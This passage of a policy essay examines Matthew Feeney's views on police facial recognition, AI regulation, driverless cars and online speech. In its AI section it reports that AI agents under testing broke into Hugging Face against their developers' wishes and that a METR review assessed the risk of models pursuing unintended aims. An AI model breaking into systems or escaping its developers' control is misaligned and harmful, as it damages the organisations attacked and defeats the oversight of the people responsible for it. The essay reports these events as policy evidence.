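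London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) argues the opposite. From October 2025 to March 2026 it attached live facial recognition cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* listed people wanted for kidnap and rape among those arrested, and reported that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year before.

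The arrests are a real benefit that Feeney's rules would have prevented. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because a comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. Police also use the cameras for much more than finding dangerous offenders. Zoë Garbett (2026) found in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the cameras led mainly to arrests for theft, that police did not use them to find missing people, and that the watchlists included children. She wrote the report as a Green member of the London Assembly.

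### Errors and accurate surveillance

Some critics object to police facial recognition because it misidentifies people. Others object that it makes everyone too easy to identify, even if it never makes a mistake.

Live systems now make few errors for the number of people they scan. In two six-hour operations in Peterborough in 2026, police scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of fewer than 600 people (McMillan, 2026, *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*). The software produced ten alerts, and police confirmed nine. In London, cameras scanned more than 3 million people in a year (Big Brother Watch, 2025). The Met counted ten false alerts in that time, eight of them for Black people. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, said trials by the British Transport Police in 2026 had a "100% fail rate". A single false alert can produce that rate if nobody on the watchlist walks past, so the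 percentage means little without the number of alerts.

Searches of stored photographs have a worse record. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use for these searches by looking for people whose photographs were not in the database. At one setting, the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. A single threshold does not protect everyone equally, so Feeney would do better to set a maximum error rate for each group.

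A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours because software had matched his old driving licence photograph with a shoplifter on video. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States. In Britain, Wilding (2026) reported in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton in January 2026 for a burglary more than 100 miles away. The Met handcuffed Colin McMahon in a London street after a camera linked him to a theft from Ikea. He had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time of the theft, and magistrates acquitted him, according to Starkey (2026) in *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*.

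Feeney takes these errors seriously, but his argument rests on privacy. He wrote in 2019 that there would be "serious concerns" even if real-time recognition were "100 percent accurate". With perfect software he would no longer need a threshold, but he would still want to keep innocent people's pictures out of the library and stop police from identifying people at a protest. In Peterborough the software made at most one mistake, but police scanned more than 56,000 faces that produced no alert. Greater accuracy would not resolve Feeney's objection to scanning those people, and may strengthen it by giving police a reason to install more cameras.

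The restricted library would also prevent some wrongful arrests. Detroit's police could not have matched Williams through his driving licence photo if they could search only photos of people with outstanding warrants.

### Feeney at Big Brother Watch

Feeney joined Big Brother Watch in January 2025, as he announced on Bluesky, and has spoken for it on several subjects. In December 2025, he told GB News that the government's digital identity plan was a "significant threat to civil liberty" (Pearce, 2025, *Labour's plans for digital ID branded 'threat to civil liberty'*).

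His first comment on facial recognition under his own name for the group was about private companies. In a BBC discussion in October 2025 about cameras in shops, he said people had told the group that shops had wrongly barred them after a false match (Big Brother Watch, *Debate on live facial recognition*, 2025). In 2021 he had mentioned only the benefits of private facial recognition, but under his light-touch approach, a demonstrated harm such as wrongful exclusion from a shop can justify a new rule.

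Feeney has been blunter about the police. On 26 January 2026 Shabana Mahmood, then Home Secretary, announced a rollout of facial recognition across England and Wales while her department was still consulting the public about the law. In his response, which Big Brother Watch (2026) published, Feeney described a system "better suited for an authoritarian state than a liberal democracy". He said that police watchlists had included victims and witnesses, and asked Mahmood to halt live facial recognition until the consultation and a court case had ended.

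A month later, police planned to scan football supporters at Everton's match against Manchester United. Big Brother Watch's *Police to scan football fans' faces in Liverpool using live facial recognition* (2026) quotes Feeney as saying that police should not use the technology until, "at the very bare minimum", a legal framework governs who can be on a watchlist and where and when police can use the technology.

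Feeney does not call for a permanent ban in either statement. Both are consistent with his view on San Francisco that police should wait until proper rules exist. In the Everton statement, he leaves open the possibility of lawful live scanning, which he had wanted to prohibit outright in 2019. The phrase "bare minimum" suggests that he would ask for more than a framework, though he had little room to list all his conditions in a short comment to a broadcaster. He probably still prefers regulation, but he has not said publicly whether he would now accept live scanning under strict rules.

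Big Brother Watch itself has often sounded less willing to compromise. In August 2019 it published an article arguing that regulation would be "a life raft" for live facial recognition and that Britain needed a ban. By August 2025, in *Notting Hill Carnival* (2025), it was asking Parliament to legislate for safeguards. Feeney's name is on neither article.

### British law and the new cameras

No Act of Parliament specifically governs police facial recognition. The Home Office opened its consultation on a legal framework in December 2025 but limited it to law enforcement, as Page noted in *Two cameras, two rules*. It therefore doesn't cover the shops that Feeney complained about. In May 2026 the government promised a framework and a single regulator as part of a Police Reform Bill, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

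In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, partly because the force's policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras. Carlo brought a similar challenge against the Met with Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped and questioned after a false match. They argued that the Met's use of the technology was not "in accordance with law". The High Court accepted the Met's policy and ruled for the force in April 2026 (5 Essex Chambers, *Bobby Talalay for successful Met Commissioner in landmark facial recognition case*, 2026). Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

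The Metropolitan Police can now reply to Feeney that its policy provides a legal framework of sorts. But the police wrote that policy and can change it without Parliament's approval, which they could not do with an Act.

The Met is expanding its use of facial recognition before Parliament decides. It plans to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). They are part of a wider scheme for the West End and Soho. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that the scheme's cameras scan faces only during operations with officers present. In September the Home Secretary urged police chiefs to use facial recognition at protests, a use Feeney has warned about since 2018.

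Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that in November the Met began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that can identify a person on the spot. Officers choose whom to scan, so each device checks far fewer people than a camera on a lamppost does. Their use is still close to what Zehnder hoped for in Las Vegas, and Feeney's 2019 rules would forbid it.

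## Rules for private technology: AI, driverless cars and online speech

Feeney would not wait for proof that handheld face scanners had harmed anyone before stopping police from using them. He asks for far more evidence before the government restricts private companies' AI, even though some of the people who build it fear that it could kill everyone.

### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of the leading AI companies. Researchers call the danger of extinction from AI existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent loss of human control.

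Feeney replied that June in an article for CapX, *There's more to AI than "killing all humans"* (2023), which the magazine Property Chronicle reprinted. He thought the warnings were worth taking seriously but did not think they justified the pause in AI research that an open letter had demanded in March. He found it unhelpful to list AI with pandemics, which are fairly common, and nuclear weapons, which one country has used twice in one war. He called AI's potential to cause mass casualties "currently theoretical" and said each of the three dangers needed different remedies.

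Feeney's main objection to the statement was that people who agreed on very little could all sign it. He illustrated this with two invented characters. Pessimistic Peter expects human-level AI within a few years and is convinced that it will escape control and threaten humanity with extinction. He wants governments to license AI development and imprison people who do it in secret. Cautious Catherine thinks extinction is unlikely but would like the government to audit AI laboratories regularly. Peter also wants stricter lockdowns in the next pandemic, while Catherine would not accept another lockdown. Feeney concluded that if both could sign the statement, there was "not much to be gleaned from it".

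He gave both a probability and a cost only for nuclear weapons. The last row of this table divides one of those figures by the other.

| | Pessimistic Peter | Cautious Catherine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 50% | 0.5% |
| Yearly spending on prevention | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Spending divided by probability | $20 trillion | $200 trillion |

Dividing the amount each of them would pay by the probability they give the disaster shows how bad they must think it would be. Someone who would pay $10 to remove a 50 per cent chance of a loss must think the loss at least as bad as losing $20. Catherine puts a price on the disaster ten times as high as Peter's, but he would spend ten times as much as she would, only because he thinks it a hundred times as likely. A government would need to know both the probability and the price before it could set a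 budget, and it can't learn either from a signature.

The calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only half, both results would double, and Catherine's would still be ten times Peter's. Also, the percentages are the odds of a single nuclear strike in Ukraine, so the results do not measure what either of them would pay to save humanity.

The example supports Feeney's point, but he missed how useful Peter and Catherine's agreement is. Both would spend at least $1 trillion a year on prevention, so a government spending much less could conclude that it should spend more without knowing which of them was right about the odds. On AI, both want the state to oversee the laboratories, which British law did not require in 2023. Similarly, two doctors who put the chance that a lump is cancerous at 5 per cent and 50 per cent may both order a biopsy, though they would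 disagree about operating at once. The extinction statement likewise cannot justify Peter's prison sentences, but it is a reason to investigate. It also matters that company heads signed it, because they usually have a commercial reason to play down the dangers of their products, although some critics suspected that they wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

Feeney asked everyone in the debate to be more precise. People who fear extinction should state what the threat is, how likely it is and what sacrifices would be worth making to reduce it. Those who do not fear it should tell their critics what risks would justify intervention. This is good advice, but Feeney did not follow it in the article, where he gave no probability of his own and named no level of risk at which he would accept Catherine's audits or Peter's licences.

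Warnings about AI have since become more urgent, but not always more precise. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Feeney could fairly ask what probability Christiano had in mind, since a "meaningful risk" could be 2 per cent or 40.

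Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) did use a number, in a hypothetical where Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would accept that from an aircraft maker, and it is hard to think of benefits from AI that would justify such odds. If the odds were one in a million, Feeney's worry about losing a technology that might help stop the next pandemic would carry much more weight. He is right that the number matters, but anything near one in 10 would count against his position.

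### Regulating what people do with AI

Feeney (2023) set out his own proposals in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, a report for the Centre for Policy Studies published on 12 October, shortly before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The report challenged common fears about AI. The think tank's summary called "sci-fi narratives" about AI's destructive potential popular but overblown.

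The report accepted that AI could do harm and that some safety regulation was necessary. Feeney wanted Britain to take a "grown-up and proportionate attitude" and lead other countries towards rules for the use of technology "rather than the technology itself". He applied this approach to deepfakes, realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings made with AI. Such a law would punish a fraudster who imitated someone's voice to empty a bank account, but the company that made the voice software could still sell it to film studios.

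He also recommended a safety charter and prediction markets as consumer-friendly ways to improve safety and reassure the public. In a prediction market, people bet on future events. Suppose a contract pays £1 if an AI system causes a national power cut before 2030. If it sells for 3p, the traders together put the chance at about 3 per cent. Such markets could supply some of the probabilities that Feeney had asked for in CapX. They would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings, but traders could still put odds on smaller accidents that might come first.

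British policy has stayed close to Feeney's main recommendation. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay addressed to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, quotes the government peer Baroness Lloyd of Effra as saying that Britain regulates AI "at the point of use" through regulators who know their sectors. It accepts that this works well for some problems but argues that the most powerful AI models need their own rules.

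*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, described British law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot dangers. For example, an employer might buy software that selects workers for disciplinary action. If it picks the wrong person, the worker can complain to the employer, who may not know how the software reached its result. If a rule covers only the employer's use of the software, the developer has little reason to fix it.

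Feeney's approach works better for deepfake fraud, where a criminal uses software as he intends to cause harm, than for harm caused by faulty software. It works worst when the harm would be too great for punishment afterwards to be of any use. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, along with defences against AI tools that could help someone design a biological weapon. Feeney said in 2018 that a very high risk of death might justify intervention, so he could accept rules like these for a few companies and still keep his presumption in favour of everyone else, though he has not said that he would.

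He made these arguments mainly about Britain. His CapX article mentions neither the EU's AI Act nor American law, and his 2021 advice to Congress was about facial recognition. The Act partly fits his principle, because it puts its heaviest duties on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. But companies must meet those duties whether or not their product has harmed anyone, and the Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Someone who wants to regulate uses, and only after a demonstrated harm, would object to both.

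### Three events in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, which developed the agents, had been testing their ability to attack computer systems. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

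This was a computer crime and not a mass-casualty event, so Feeney's 2023 remark is still literally true. But he was answering people who feared that AI would act against its developers' wishes and that the developers would fail to contain it. Both have now happened on a small scale. The response partly followed his preferred approach of having courts deal with harm under existing law. California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit can work after a website break-in, but it would be no use after a catastrophe.

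The second event was METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October. Anthropic, another leading AI company, had claimed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, which supports Feeney's doubts about an immediate disaster. However, METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

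If METR is right, the risk could grow as models improve, and a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may not get it in time. The review also shows why Feeney's request for exact probabilities is hard to meet. METR, whose job is to assess these risks, was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. While nobody can give a reliable probability, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case, and Feeney puts that burden on people who want new rules. If he turns out to be wrong about an ordinary product, this does little harm because the government can still act later, but it can't act after an extinction.

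The third event supports Feeney's case more. An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these duties had been due to start in August 2026. The delay supports Feeney's general view that legislators find it hard to write workable rules for a technology in advance. It does not show that the duties would have stifled innovation, because companies have not had to follow them.

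Feeney does not appear to have publicly revised his view. In June 2024 a London cinema cancelled a screening of an AI-written film after complaints, and he wrote on Bluesky that he looked forward to people seeing such decisions as "misguided luddite nonsense". In another post that October, he compared policing pupils' use of AI to banning calculators in the classroom when pupils will use them for homework anyway. Neither post shows whether he still considers the danger of mass casualties theoretical.

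### Driverless cars

Driverless cars, one of the subjects of Feeney's project at Cato, are an easier case for permissionless innovation because human-driven cars are so dangerous. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and killed 10 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year. If a regulator kept them off the road for a year, its accident figures would not show that those 400 deaths resulted from the delay.

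In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. States license drivers and set most insurance and liability rules. A light-touch approach would keep that arrangement, let injured people sue, and add rules when crashes reveal faults. It would not require companies to prove that their cars are nearly perfect before selling rides.

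The calculation works only if the cars are safer, and the company that makes them holds most of the evidence. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Feeney's approach of waiting for evidence of harm makes sense only if companies have to hand that evidence over. It needs a rule like the federal requirement, in place since 2021, that they report serious crashes, even though such a rule burdens private firms.

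### Online speech

While at Cato, Feeney defended Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. It also protects a site that removes posts it considers objectionable. Without the law, a restaurant that disliked a bad review could threaten to sue the site that published it. Because the site would not know whether the review was true, its safest course would be to delete it. But the law can also protect a company that knows a post is defamatory and leaves it up.

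Feeney made a similar argument about incentives when Parliament was considering the Online Safety Bill, which gave internet companies legal duties to protect their users. *Corrected oral evidence* (2022) records his testimony to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2022. The government had just dropped the bill's provisions on material that was legal but harmful to adults. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose research had inspired the bill's approach, said these had mostly required companies to be open about their policies and had not obliged them to remove anything. Feeney replied that the big companies would probably have removed too much legal material anyway.

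He welcomed the change but thought the bill's duties to protect children would have much the same effect. A website cannot easily tell a child from an adult, so a company facing large fines would sensibly treat every user as a child. He also warned that material labelled as harmful might be useful for teaching children about risks. When the committee's chair suggested there were trade-offs, he answered that "maybe they are worth it" and that lawmakers should decide.

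Richard Collard of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued for the bill at the same hearing. Molly Russell, a schoolgirl, had killed herself after seeing a stream of posts about suicide and self-harm, and a coroner had concluded that social media contributed to her death. The charity's helpline had held 24,000 counselling sessions in a year with children who had suicidal thoughts. Collard said that the companies' algorithms often sent such posts to children who had not looked for them. This is demonstrated harm by Feeney's own standard, so he and Collard must disagree about which rule to adopt.

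The bill became law in 2023, and its age checks began in July 2025. Feeney, by then at Big Brother Watch, told Sky News that "good intentions don't necessarily make good law". He said children could get round the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, while adults would have to upload identification to see "completely legal speech" (Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners warn new age checking rules come at the cost to freedoms* (2025)).

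Within days, VPN apps were the most downloaded on Apple's British app store, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The downloads show how easily people can avoid the checks, but not how many of those people were children, since adults who did not want to upload their passports also had reason to use a VPN. The government's technology secretary responded by accusing people who wanted to roll back the Act of siding with "predators", according to PC Gamer's *UK secretary of state for science, innovation and technology says you're on...* Collard had already given a better answer, which was that a teenager who wants to see pornography may well install a VPN, but a child who never went looking for posts about suicide has no reason to. Age checks could still help that child, though a rule against recommending such posts to anyone who had not asked for them would do so without collecting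 adults' identification.
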